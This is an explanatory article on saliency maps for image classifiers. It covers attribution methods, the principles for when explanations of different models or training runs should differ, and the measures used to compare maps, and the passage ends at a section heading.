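# Do saliency maps distinguish different models? Sensitivity of explanations to architecture and training run

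## What is a saliency map, and how is one computed?

A saliency map is an array of scores that measure how much each pixel, patch or word of an input mattered to a machine-learning model's output. It is also called a "sensitivity map" or "pixel attribution map". For example, a heatmap drawn over a photograph might highlight the head and wings of a bird that an image classifier labelled correctly. An attribution method computes the scores from a model, an input and usually a class. Engineers use saliency maps to debug models and look for bias, which only works if the map depends on the model and not only on the input.

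### Classifiers, logits and architectures

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and computes a number, called a logit, for each class it can assign. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Attribution methods usually explain a logit rather than a probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced gradient saliency maps for deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They preferred logits since the probability of one class can rise merely because the logits of the others fall.

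The network turns pixels into logits using its weights, the adjustable numbers (often many millions) by which it multiplies the values passing through it. The architecture is the arrangement of layers and operations that use those weights. Two networks can have the same architecture and entirely different weights.

The two main architectures for images are convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network slides filters, which are small grids of weights (often 3 × 3), across the image. At every position it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is a feature map, a grid of numbers showing where the filter responded. Later layers filter the feature maps of earlier ones and shrink the grid, so each value in a late layer depends on a large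 area of the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and adds one extra "class token". Its layers use self-attention, in which each token takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, with weights that the network computes afresh for every image. In the original design, the network computes the logits from the class token after the last layer. Many later transformers have no class token, as Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a benchmark of attribution methods on both kinds of network.

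### Training runs and seeds

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step until the logits fit a set of labelled examples. A training run is this process from start to finish, and it involves several random choices. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) lists the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to prevent overfitting. Many runs also crop or flip the training images at random. A seed is the number that starts the computer's pseudo-random number generator. The same seed gives the same sequence of numbers, and therefore the same choices, if nothing else about the run changes.

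A seed may control less than one would expect. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that combine images and text, reports results over three seeds, but the seed set only the starting weights and dropout. It was not passed to the code that shuffles the data, so all three runs went through the examples in the same order. Some randomness is not controlled by any seed. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. *The FID Lottery* (2026) describes 24 retrainings of an image generator in which this rounding effect remained even though the starting weights, data order and training noise were the same.

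These small differences grow during training. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, 100 times for each source of randomness. Accuracy was about 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points across runs that differed only in their starting weights. But any two of these networks classified about 10.7% of the test images differently, on average. The figure was 10.6% when only the shuffling varied and 10.5% when only processor rounding varied. Even changing a single starting weight by the smallest step that a 32-bit number allows made accuracy vary roughly as much as any of the other sources.

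Later results for language models are similar. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five runs that differed only in starting weights had a standard deviation in final loss (the error that training minimises) of 0.0076. The standard deviation was 0.0072 when only the data order differed, and 0.0082 when both differed. A retrained copy, which has the same architecture and data but new random choices, is thus about as accurate as the original but doesn't compute the same function.

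### The gradient map of a linear model

The simplest case is a weighted sum of two inputs:

f(x) = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

The gradient of f is its list of slopes, which give how much f rises for a small increase in each input. Here the slopes are the weights, so the gradient map is (w₁, w₂) whatever the input. With weights 3 and −1 the map is (3, −1), and with weights 1 and 2 it is (1, 2). Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) use this example to illustrate how a map should respond when the weights change. Their paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed comparing a trained network's maps with those of a randomised one.

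A deep network has no single list of slopes, because the slopes change with the input. Simonyan and colleagues therefore treat the network as linear in a small neighbourhood of one image and take the slopes there. Backpropagation, which also computes the slopes needed for training, finds them in one pass by applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer from the logit back to the pixels.

### Six methods built on gradients

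Let S be the logit of the class to explain, x the input and xᵢ one of its pixels. The gradient map gives each pixel its slope:

∂S/∂xᵢ

For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each colour channel's slope at a pixel and keep the largest. But a slope describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient map assigns no importance to the function's only input.

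Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the pixel's value:

xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

In the linear model with weights (3, −1) and input (2, 4), the scores are 6 and −4, which add up to the output, 2. However, a pixel with value zero always scores zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is encoded as 0, the map can never highlight the ball.

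Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input and multiplies the average by the distance moved:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The baseline represents the absence of any feature. For images, it is often plain black. Software approximates the integral with about 20 to 300 gradient calculations. For the function that flattens out, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest. Multiplying the average slope of ½ by the distance of 2 gives the input a score of 1, which equals the rise in the function. The scores always sum to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness.

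For a linear model the slope is w at every point of the path, so Integrated Gradients gives (x − x′) times w. Adebayo and colleagues print w/2 in place of w because they mistakenly integrate wα, when the gradient is w. With weights (3, −1), input (2, 4) and a zero baseline, the correct scores are again 6 and −4, which sum to the output of 2, as completeness requires. Halved scores would sum to 1. The paper's experiments do not depend on this derivation, and halving every score would not change the pattern of a map.

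The choice of baseline has larger consequences. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of f(x) = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, so anyone comparing two models' maps has to hold such settings constant.

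SmoothGrad averages the maps of N noisy copies of the input:

(1/N) × Σₙ E(x + gₙ)

Here E is any map, usually the gradient, and each gₙ is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise. Smilkov and colleagues found that the gradient can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, and averaging smooths out these fluctuations. In their trials, noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little difference.

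Guided Backpropagation alters the backward pass itself. Let a be the input to a ReLU and R the signal that reaches it from the layer above. The signal it passes down is:

R × [a > 0] × [R > 0]

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. Ordinary backpropagation uses only the bracket containing a, and the other bracket discards every negative signal. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) devised the method in *Striving for Simplicity* to get sharper pictures of what activates a neuron, and they state that it does not compute a true gradient.

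Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stops at the last convolutional layer and never descends to the pixels. It weights each feature map Aₖ by the average slope of the logit over that map's Z positions, then adds the weighted maps:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ·Aₖ)

The ReLU keeps only the regions that raise the logit. For VGG, a widely used convolutional network, the map is a coarse 14 × 14 grid, which software enlarges to the image's size. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged grid by the Guided Backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

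### Other ways to make a map

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the logit among the neurons of the layer below according to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer down to the input, keeping the total the same. In a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to the weighted sums), one common version of LRP gives the same map as gradient times input.

SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the features of an input one at a time and credits each with the change in output, averaged over all possible orders. Computing this average exactly takes 2ᵈ evaluations for d features, so software estimates it from samples for most models.

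LIME and occlusion need only the model's outputs. LIME switches off random parts of the input, records the outputs, and fits a simple linear model to the results, using that linear model's coefficients as the scores. Occlusion slides a grey or black patch over the image and scores each region by how far the output drops when the patch covers it.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, works only on transformers. It averages each layer's attention matrix with an identity matrix, which represents the information that each token carries forward unchanged, and multiplies the results across layers. In a vision transformer, the class token's row of the final product is the map. The calculation uses no logits, so, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes, rollout estimates each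 patch's contribution regardless of which class has the highest logit. Rollout also requires a class token that attends to the whole image. Of the eight networks that Nishankar and colleagues tested, only the original type of vision transformer has one.

Each method produces a heatmap over the same photograph. The heatmap's pattern may come from the trained weights, but also from the architecture, the baseline, or the edges and dark areas of the photograph. In the linear model, changing the weights directly changes the gradient map. For deep networks and the methods in common use, experiments can test whether the map changes noticeably when the network is replaced with another.

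## When should two models or two predictions get different explanations?

Before measuring whether maps change, one needs a rule for when they should. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, a benchmark of attribution methods for image classifiers, tie the rule to the prediction. Let Φ(f, x) be the map that a method Φ returns for model f and input x. Let f′ be a second model, and let t be a transformation of the image, such as a rotation or a change in contrast. Two implications state when maps should differ:

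f(x) ≠ f′(x) ⇒ Φ(f, x) ≠ Φ(f′, x)

f(x) ≠ f(t(x)) ⇒ Φ(f, x) ≠ Φ(f, t(x))

The upper line is a form of model sensitivity. The lower line applies the same idea to one model and two inputs. If a network recognises a flamingo but labels the transformed photograph an ibis, the map should change. The companion rule, consistency, covers transformations that leave the prediction alone:

f(x) = f(t(x)) ⇒ Φ(f, x) = Φ(f, t(x))

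If t moves pixels, for instance by flipping the image, the benchmark flips the second map back before comparing.

Both kinds of rule are needed because each is easy to satisfy alone. A method that always returned the same map would be perfectly consistent but insensitive to the model, while one that returned random noise would be sensitive but inconsistent. Daroya and colleagues therefore score each property as an average over many pairs of maps and take the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

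Here f(x) is a class label, so two networks that both predict "flamingo", one with a probability of 51% and the other with 99%, count as agreeing. These rules don't specify whether their maps should match, because consistency only compares two inputs to the same model. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, address this case using a distance D between models and a distance d between explanations. If D is below some tolerance, d must be small, and if D is above another tolerance, d must be large. Their weaker version allows very different models to get similar explanations, as long as this is improbable.

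The answer then depends on the choice of D. Schuster and Boge suggest comparing the models' output probabilities, but add that a measure may sometimes have to consider architecture too. They write that a saliency map should presumably explain a transformer and a convolutional network differently. But if the two networks gave the same probabilities for every image, a distance based on outputs would be zero, and the maps would have to match.

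### Sensitivity and implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues start from the function that the network computes. The name of their Sensitivity axiom is misleading in this context, because the axiom concerns the inputs of a single model. Part (a) requires that if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the model's output differs too, that feature gets a non-zero score. The gradient fails this test on the function from the previous section that rises to 1 and then stays flat. Part (b) requires a score of zero for any feature that the function does not depend on.

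Implementation invariance requires that two networks get identical maps if they give equal outputs for all inputs. The argument is that attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, and this definition does not involve how the network is built. Training can also reach different weights that produce the same function, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider it undesirable for a map to depend on which weights training reached.

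Gradients satisfy the axiom because the chain rule gives the same slope however one splits a function into steps. Integrated Gradients also satisfies it because it uses only gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds SmoothGrad and SHAP to the list. The axiom does not hold for layer-wise relevance propagation or for DeepLIFT, a related method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a baseline. Both methods replace slopes with differences over a finite step, and the chain rule does not generally hold for such differences.

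The table sets out what each principle requires of a pair of maps.

| Case | Prediction-based rules, including consistency | Sensitivity (a) and (b) | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different weights, same function | No demand | No demand | Same map |
| Different functions, same prediction at this input | No demand | Sometimes different maps | No demand |
| Different predictions at this input | Different maps | Sometimes different maps | No demand |
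| Same model, another input | Different maps if the prediction changes; matching maps if a transformation leaves it unchanged | No demand | No demand |
| Same model and input, another class | No demand | Sometimes different maps | No demand |

Two functions sometimes need different maps even where their outputs agree, because one uses a feature that the other ignores. For example, take f(x) = x and the constant function f′(x) = 1, with a baseline of 0. Both return 1 at x = 1, but part (a) requires a non-zero score for x under f, and part (b) requires a score of zero under f′.

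### Different weights, same function

It is easy to change a network's weights without changing its function. Doubling the weights and bias that feed a ReLU neuron, and halving the weights that lead out of it, has no effect on the output. Adding neurons that cancel out has no effect either. For example, these are the same function:

g(x) = 2x

h(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(−2x)

The second ReLU in h is zero for positive x, and the first is zero for negative x. At x = −1, both functions return −2 and have a slope of 2.

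Because g has no ReLU, Guided Backpropagation reduces to the ordinary gradient and gives a score of 2. In h, only the second ReLU is active at x = −1, and the minus sign in front of it makes the signal from above −1. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies this by the inner slope of −2 and gets 2. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals, so it gives a score of 0. The method therefore breaks implementation invariance. It also breaks part (a) of Sensitivity, since moving x from a baseline of 0 to −1 changes the output of h. The fault disappears at x = 1, where both networks get a score of 2.

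Since g and h depend on x in exactly the same way, the difference between the scores of 2 and 0 comes from how the method treats ReLUs. An experimenter who only checked whether maps differ between architectures would still count that difference as a success.

Whether two classifiers compute the same function also depends on whether one compares their logits or their probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same arbitrary function g(x) to every logit. This multiplies every term in the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels, so the probabilities and the training loss stay the same for every input. But the gradient of every logit changes by the gradient of g, which can be arbitrary.

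Suppose a classifier has two logits, S₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and S₂ = 0. At (1, 1) the probability of class 1 is about 73%, and the gradient map of S₁ is (2, −1). Adding g = −2x₁ + 5x₂ to both logits changes S₁ to 4x₂ and its map to (0, 4). The score for x₁ drops from 2 to 0, although the classifier's probabilities stay the same at every point. If the function to explain is the vector of logits, the two classifiers are different functions, and their maps may differ. Sundararajan and colleagues, however, define a network as a function with values between 0 and 1. On that definition the two classifiers are equivalent, and gradient maps of logits violate implementation invariance.

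*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on a VGG network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. A deliberate alteration left the network's probabilities unchanged, but its logit-based heatmaps then tended to highlight the upper left corner whatever the class. Heatmaps based on probabilities did not change. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two ordinary training runs could in principle also end with the same outputs and very different logit gradients, since the loss does not constrain g.

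One remedy is to take the gradient of the probability pᵢ instead of the logit Sᵢ:

∇pᵢ = pᵢ × (∇Sᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇Sⱼ)

The gradient of g cancels because the probabilities sum to 1. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand use this formula in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* to show that the gradient vanishes as pᵢ approaches 0 or 1. A confident network would therefore get an almost empty map. Subtracting one logit from another also removes g and avoids this problem, but the map then explains why the network favours one class over a particular alternative.

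Srinivas and Fleuret propose that logit gradients usually look sensible because the logits of a normally trained network also contain an implicit model of what images in each class look like. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Training a network to match the distribution of real images more closely made its gradient maps more structured, though accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Weakening the match made the maps less structured. If their proposal is right, two networks' logit maps can differ because of this implicit model, even when the networks separate the classes in the same way.

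### Different functions that agree at this input

The two linear models from the previous section, with weights (3, −1) and (1, 2), both output 7 at the input (3, 2). Gradient times input gives (9, −2) for the first model and (3, 4) for the second. Both maps are correct. Each sums to 7, but the input features contribute different amounts in the two models, and a method that returned the same map for both would not show this difference.

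*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often models that make the same predictions on tabular data get different explanations. The study ranked features by their SHAP scores and made 93,510 comparisons between such models across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order. Rankings mostly agreed within a model family but often differed between tree-based and linear models. In the paper's illustration, both kinds of model rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor is prior convictions in one explanation and age in the other.

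The two models' explanations can differ because they handle combinations of features differently. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its weight times its value's distance from the average, regardless of the other features. A tree-based model can learn that two features matter in combination, and its scores then depend on both. Thackshanaramana argues that if the true relationship contains such combinations, more data will not make the explanations agree. This is consistent with implementation invariance because the models compute different functions, even though they issue the same labels.

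In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) give two principles for when explanations should differ between models in a Rashomon set, a group of models that perform about equally well. "Model relativism" requires explanations to differ when models make similar predictions by different internal mechanisms, so that someone choosing between them can see, for instance, which one uses a protected attribute such as race. "On-manifold evaluation" limits this by requiring the same explanations for realistic inputs if the models differ only on unrealistic ones.

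The limit addresses a known form of cheating. SHAP and LIME query a model on artificial combinations of features. A developer can build a model that discriminates on all realistic inputs but not on the artificial ones, and the explanations will then fail to show the discrimination. Implementation invariance does not prevent this, because the disguised and undisguised models are different functions.

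For images, though, the on-manifold principle is hard to reconcile with most saliency maps. Gradients depend on how a network responds to slight changes in single pixels, and occlusion depends on how it responds when patches are covered. Neither change produces a natural image, so two networks that agreed on every real photograph could still get different maps. Under this principle, that difference would be an error.

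### Different predictions at this input

A change of prediction seems the clearest reason for a map to change, but even here there are exceptions. Consider this model at the input (1, 1):

f = 2x₁ − x₂ + b

Suppose the model f = 2x₁ − x₂ + b predicts "yes" when f is above zero, and both inputs equal 1. With b = 0, the output is 1 and the prediction is "yes". With b = −2, the output is −1 and the prediction is "no". The gradient map is (2, −1) in both cases because b doesn't affect the slopes. Gradient times input gives the same map because both inputs equal 1, and so does Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. All three methods break the rule that different predictions should get different maps.

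They do so while still satisfying completeness. With b = 0 the output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and with b = −2 it rises from −2 to −1. The scores sum to 1, which equals the rise in both cases.

An applicant whom the old model approved and the new model turns down would see the same map from both and learn nothing about what had changed. Both models respond identically to changes in x₁ and x₂ everywhere, and a map with one score per input cannot show a change in the bias b, which is not an input. One could blame the methods for this omission, but the gradient seems defensible to the extent that its map is only meant to describe the model's response to its inputs.

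It is weaker for Integrated Gradients, which is meant to account for the output. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline where the output is close to zero. With b = −2, the input (0, 0) no longer qualifies. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, −2) both do, but they produce different maps, (0, −1) and (2, −3). Both maps sum to the new output of −1, and there is no reason based on the model to prefer either. The practical solution is to report the output at the baseline next to the map. With (0, 0) as the baseline, that output is 0 for one model and −2 for the other.

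The choice of class can also hide the problem. If software explains whichever class the model predicts, and the score for "no" is −f, the map flips to (−2, 1) when the prediction changes to "no". The signs change only because the software is now explaining −f instead of f. A display of absolute values would still show (2, 1) for both predictions.

The requirement is thus too strong as a universal rule but reasonable as a tendency. Daroya and colleagues compare a model with an earlier stage of the same training run, so many weights differ rather than a single bias, and an occasional exception lowers the average only slightly. Schuster and Boge's weaker version explicitly allows exceptions.

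Maps can also differ for no good reason, as when a bias cancels out a change in how the inputs are encoded. If we start from b = 0, subtract 1 from every input value and add a bias of 1 to compensate, the input (1, 1) becomes (0, 0) and the output is still 1. Gradient times input changes from (2, −1) to (0, 0), as does Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) reports this effect for two networks that read handwritten digits, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Plain gradients matched across the two networks, as did Integrated Gradients once its baseline was a black image in each encoding rather than the number zero.

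### The same model with another input or class

The consistency rule can fail when applied to another input, because a network may give the same label for different reasons. If shifting a photograph pushes a bird's beak out of the frame, for example, the network may still recognise the bird by its wings, and the saliency map should then change. Daroya and colleagues reduce this risk by using only transformations that the networks saw in training, but they still define agreement by the label alone.

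None of the rules above generally requires maps for two classes to differ. Class sensitivity is a separate requirement, based on each class's logit being a different function of the same image. A map of why a network might answer "dog" should normally differ from a map of why it might answer "cat". As with two models, there are legitimate exceptions, such as two logits that differ only by a constant.

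### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Retrained copies of a network are the most disputed case. Whether their maps should differ depends on what the user wants to learn.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe the choice using two versions of SHAP. Both fill in values for features that they treat as unknown. The interventional version does this without regard to the known features, while the observational version uses values that tend to accompany them. For example, suppose a linear model predicts mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Interventional SHAP gives body mass index a score of zero because the model does not use it. Observational SHAP gives it a nonzero score because it is correlated with features that the model does use, which violates part (b) of Sensitivity.

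The strongest reason to explain a particular model is that people have to live with its decisions. A loan applicant wants to know what would change this bank's answer, and an explanation of another equally accurate model doesn't help. Chen and colleagues trained a model of loan defaults and set up to ten of each applicant's top-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. Similarly, if one retrained copy of a model relies on a hospital's marker in an X-ray and another does not, an engineer looking for bias needs to see the difference. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note that under several frameworks, models trained on the same data should get similar explanations. They reject this expectation because models can reach the same prediction by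 different reasoning.

Other researchers, by contrast, use the classifier only as a tool. Woerl and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts from images of a cancer patient's tissue how the tumour will respond to treatment. A map might show which features of the tissue are responsible. The random starting weights have nothing to do with the tumour, so any part of the map that depends on them is noise. An attribution method that satisfies implementation invariance does not remove this noise, because the starting weights influence which function the network learns. Woerl and colleagues propose training many copies of the network and averaging their maps.

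Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, add an argument about trust. Doctors would not expect a routine update to change a model's explanations, and if it does, the model may be relying on accidental correlations instead of the causes of disease. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats contradictory explanations from equally accurate models as a defect that model design should prevent. Its training recipe fixes the set of concepts and the baseline in advance, so explanations from every run use the same terms, although the learned parameters still vary.

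In *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) regard the two kinds of explanation as valid for different users and compute both. Computing both is not always possible. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates feature importance from only data and predictions, without access to the model, so its estimates can at best be true to the data.

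The two goals conflict less than they seem to, because agreement between maps is only useful if the method could have produced different ones. An edge detector would produce identical maps for every retrained copy, and the cancer researcher would learn nothing about tumours from them. Averaging the maps works only if each one reflects what its copy learned. The average can then show that some copies use one feature and some another. It may not describe any single copy, though, so it would be the wrong explanation to give a loan applicant.

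Changing the models is another way to get agreement. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They first fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group. Observational SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes from the lasso than interventional SHAP did, because it spread credit across each group. Switching to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated features, also helped interventional SHAP recover more of them. The elastic net took seconds to fit, compared with six hours for the observational SHAP calculation.

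## How is the difference between two maps measured?

To test whether maps change with the model, researchers score how similar each pair of maps is. Adebayo and colleagues used four measures: rank correlation of the signed values, rank correlation of the absolute values, structural similarity (SSIM) and a correlation of edge directions. Later studies added cosine similarity, the overlap of the highest-scoring regions, and statistics over whole sets of maps. The choice of measure matters because the same pair of maps can be nearly identical on one and unrelated on another.

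### Scale and sign

Attribution methods produce scores in very different ranges, so most comparisons begin by rescaling the maps. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled each map to lie between −1 and 1. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to dividing by the largest score, because the scale of the whole map then depends on one extreme pixel. They divide by the root mean square instead:

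A / √(mean of A²)

They prefer this to the standard deviation, which measures distance from the map's average score. The average has no particular meaning, whereas a score of zero means that a pixel did not contribute.

Experimenters also choose whether to keep the signs of the scores. For example, two four-pixel maps might have scores (4, −3, 2, −1) and (−4, 3, −2, 1). Every pixel that counts for the class in one map counts against it in the other, but the maps become identical if the experimenter takes absolute values before comparing them.

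### Rank correlation, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score with its position in the order from lowest to highest, R(A) or R(B), and correlates the positions:

ρ = cov(R(A), R(B)) / (σ of R(A) × σ of R(B))

Rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. For the two four-pixel maps, it is −1 if the signs are kept and 1 if they are ignored. The signed and unsigned correlations also differed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised an ImageNet classifier from the top layer down. For Integrated Gradients, the signed correlation fell to zero almost immediately, while the unsigned correlation still reflected a visible resemblance between the maps. A researcher who computed only the signed correlation could have drawn the opposite conclusion from one who computed only the unsigned correlation.

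Rank correlation does not depend on the scale of the scores or on extreme scores, but it gives every pixel equal influence. If a bird fills a tenth of the photograph, most of the correlation comes from the order of background pixels, whose scores may all be close to zero. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, so a few large ones can dominate it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) compares a transformer's maps before and after randomisation using both measures, and the maps look more similar by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation.

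Cosine similarity multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel, adds the products and divides by the maps' overall sizes:

cos(A, B) = Σᵢ AᵢBᵢ / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

Cosine similarity, unlike Pearson correlation, does not subtract each map's average first, so it can be high for unrelated maps when all scores are positive. Suppose every score in two maps is 1 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The Pearson correlation is then about zero, but the cosine similarity is about 1/(1 + 0.2²) = 0.96.

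All these measures are also independent of where the pixels are, so shuffling the pixels of both maps in the same way would leave every score unchanged. Moving a narrow highlight three pixels to the left can therefore change a score as much as moving it to the other side of the photograph.

### SSIM and edge directions

SSIM compares the maps in small windows, which were five pixels wide in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, and averages the results. For one window the score is:

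SSIM(A, B) = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

μ is a map's mean score in the window, σ² is the variance of its scores there, and σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps. The first fraction compares the maps' average scores, and the second compares their patterns. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. By convention, C₂ is (0.03 × L)², where L is the range of possible scores, so it is 0.0009 for scores between 0 and 1.

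The constants also bring the second fraction close to 1 in flat regions, even when the two patterns are unrelated. If the variance in both maps is only 0.00001, for example, unrelated patterns give a fraction of 0.0009/0.00092, or 0.98. Two maps that are blank except for a few bright spots can thus have a high SSIM even if the spots are in different places.

A histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) describes the edges in a map. These "gradients" are changes in brightness from one pixel to the next, not the network's slopes. Software divides the map into cells and records how much edge runs in each direction within each cell. Adebayo and colleagues used cells of 16 × 16 pixels. The similarity score is the Pearson correlation between the two maps' histograms. Small shifts within a cell have little effect on it. However, the usual version of HOG treats opposite directions as the same, so reversing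 the sign of every score in a map doesn't change the result. The similarity score also tends to be high for any two maps that trace the outlines in the photograph, whatever the models have learned.

### Overlap of the top-scoring features

Users often look only at the brightest part of a heatmap, and top-10% overlap compares only that part. It is the share of the highest-scoring tenth of pixels or patches in one map that is also in the highest-scoring tenth of the other. Two unrelated maps overlap by about 0.10 on average. The measure ignores everything below the cut-off and the order above it, and a pixel that drops from the top 9% to the top 11% counts as lost.

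Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two highlighted regions share divided by the total area they cover. Its chance level depends on the size of the regions. If each covers a fraction p of the image at random, the expected IoU is roughly p/(2 − p), which is 0.04 for regions covering 8% of the image and 0.33 for regions covering half of it. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which proposes a method that learns a mask over the image, reports an IoU of 0.042 between masks from a trained network and a fully randomised one. This is about chance level if the masks cover 8% of the image, and below chance if they cover more. On the same 100 images, the Pearson correlation was 0.278 and the cosine similarity 0.357, so the masks were still somewhat similar.

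### Why noise gets the best score

Tests of model sensitivity usually count low similarity as success. Binder and colleagues prove that this favours noise. They consider two maps whose means and variances are given and whose covariance is not negative. The numerator of SSIM's second fraction, 2σ_AB + C₂, is then smallest when the covariance is zero, which is the case for two unrelated maps. The first fraction is never larger than 1 in absolute value, because 2|μ_Aμ_B| cannot exceed μ_A² + μ_B². The lowest expected SSIM is therefore at most:

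C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

With C₂ = 0.0009 and variances of 0.05, this is 0.0009/0.1009, or about 0.009. A method that ignored the model and output new random numbers each time would get this score and look almost perfectly model-sensitive. Negative covariance could make SSIM negative, but noise would still score very close to zero. Consistent with the theorem, Adebayo and colleagues measured an average SSIM of 0.00027 between gradient maps of 50 images and random maps.

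Rescaling can hide or exaggerate the effect, depending on the method. Suppose each map is divided by its maximum, and one extreme pixel outside the patches being compared makes all the other scores ten times smaller. The variances then fall from 0.05 to 0.0005, and the bound for the same unrelated patches rises from 0.009 to 0.47.

Switching to another measure does not solve the problem. Binder and colleagues prove the same result for rank correlation, whose lowest value under the corresponding condition is zero. They also prove it for the mean squared difference between maps that are each divided by their root mean square. This difference equals 2 minus twice the average product of the two divided maps, so unrelated maps with an average of zero reach the maximum of 2. In their experiments, the gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2 after randomisation. Binder and colleagues regard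 this as a possible sign of noise.

Gradient maps of deep networks fluctuate much like noise, so this matters in practice. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove the noise before comparing maps. They averaged every method's maps over 50 noisy copies of each image, as SmoothGrad does, and computed SSIM between the maps of the original network and those of increasingly randomised versions. SSIM rose strongly for the gradient and SmoothGrad, and barely changed for Guided Backpropagation. But the largest gap between methods only shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on a VGG network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet, both convolutional networks. The noise that averaging can remove seems to account for a small part of the gap.

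Hedström and colleagues also propose a test that compares no pairs of pixels. It sorts a map's scores into bins and computes the entropy ξ, which is high when the scores spread evenly over the bins:

ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy after full randomisation:

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

Fresh noise gains nothing on this test because its entropy is about the same before and after. Of ten attribution methods, none was consistently best across the four combinations of network and dataset. The test is of little use for comparing two trained networks because entropy does not depend on position. If a highlight moves from the bird's head to the sky but keeps the same scores, the result is zero.

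### Measures over many maps

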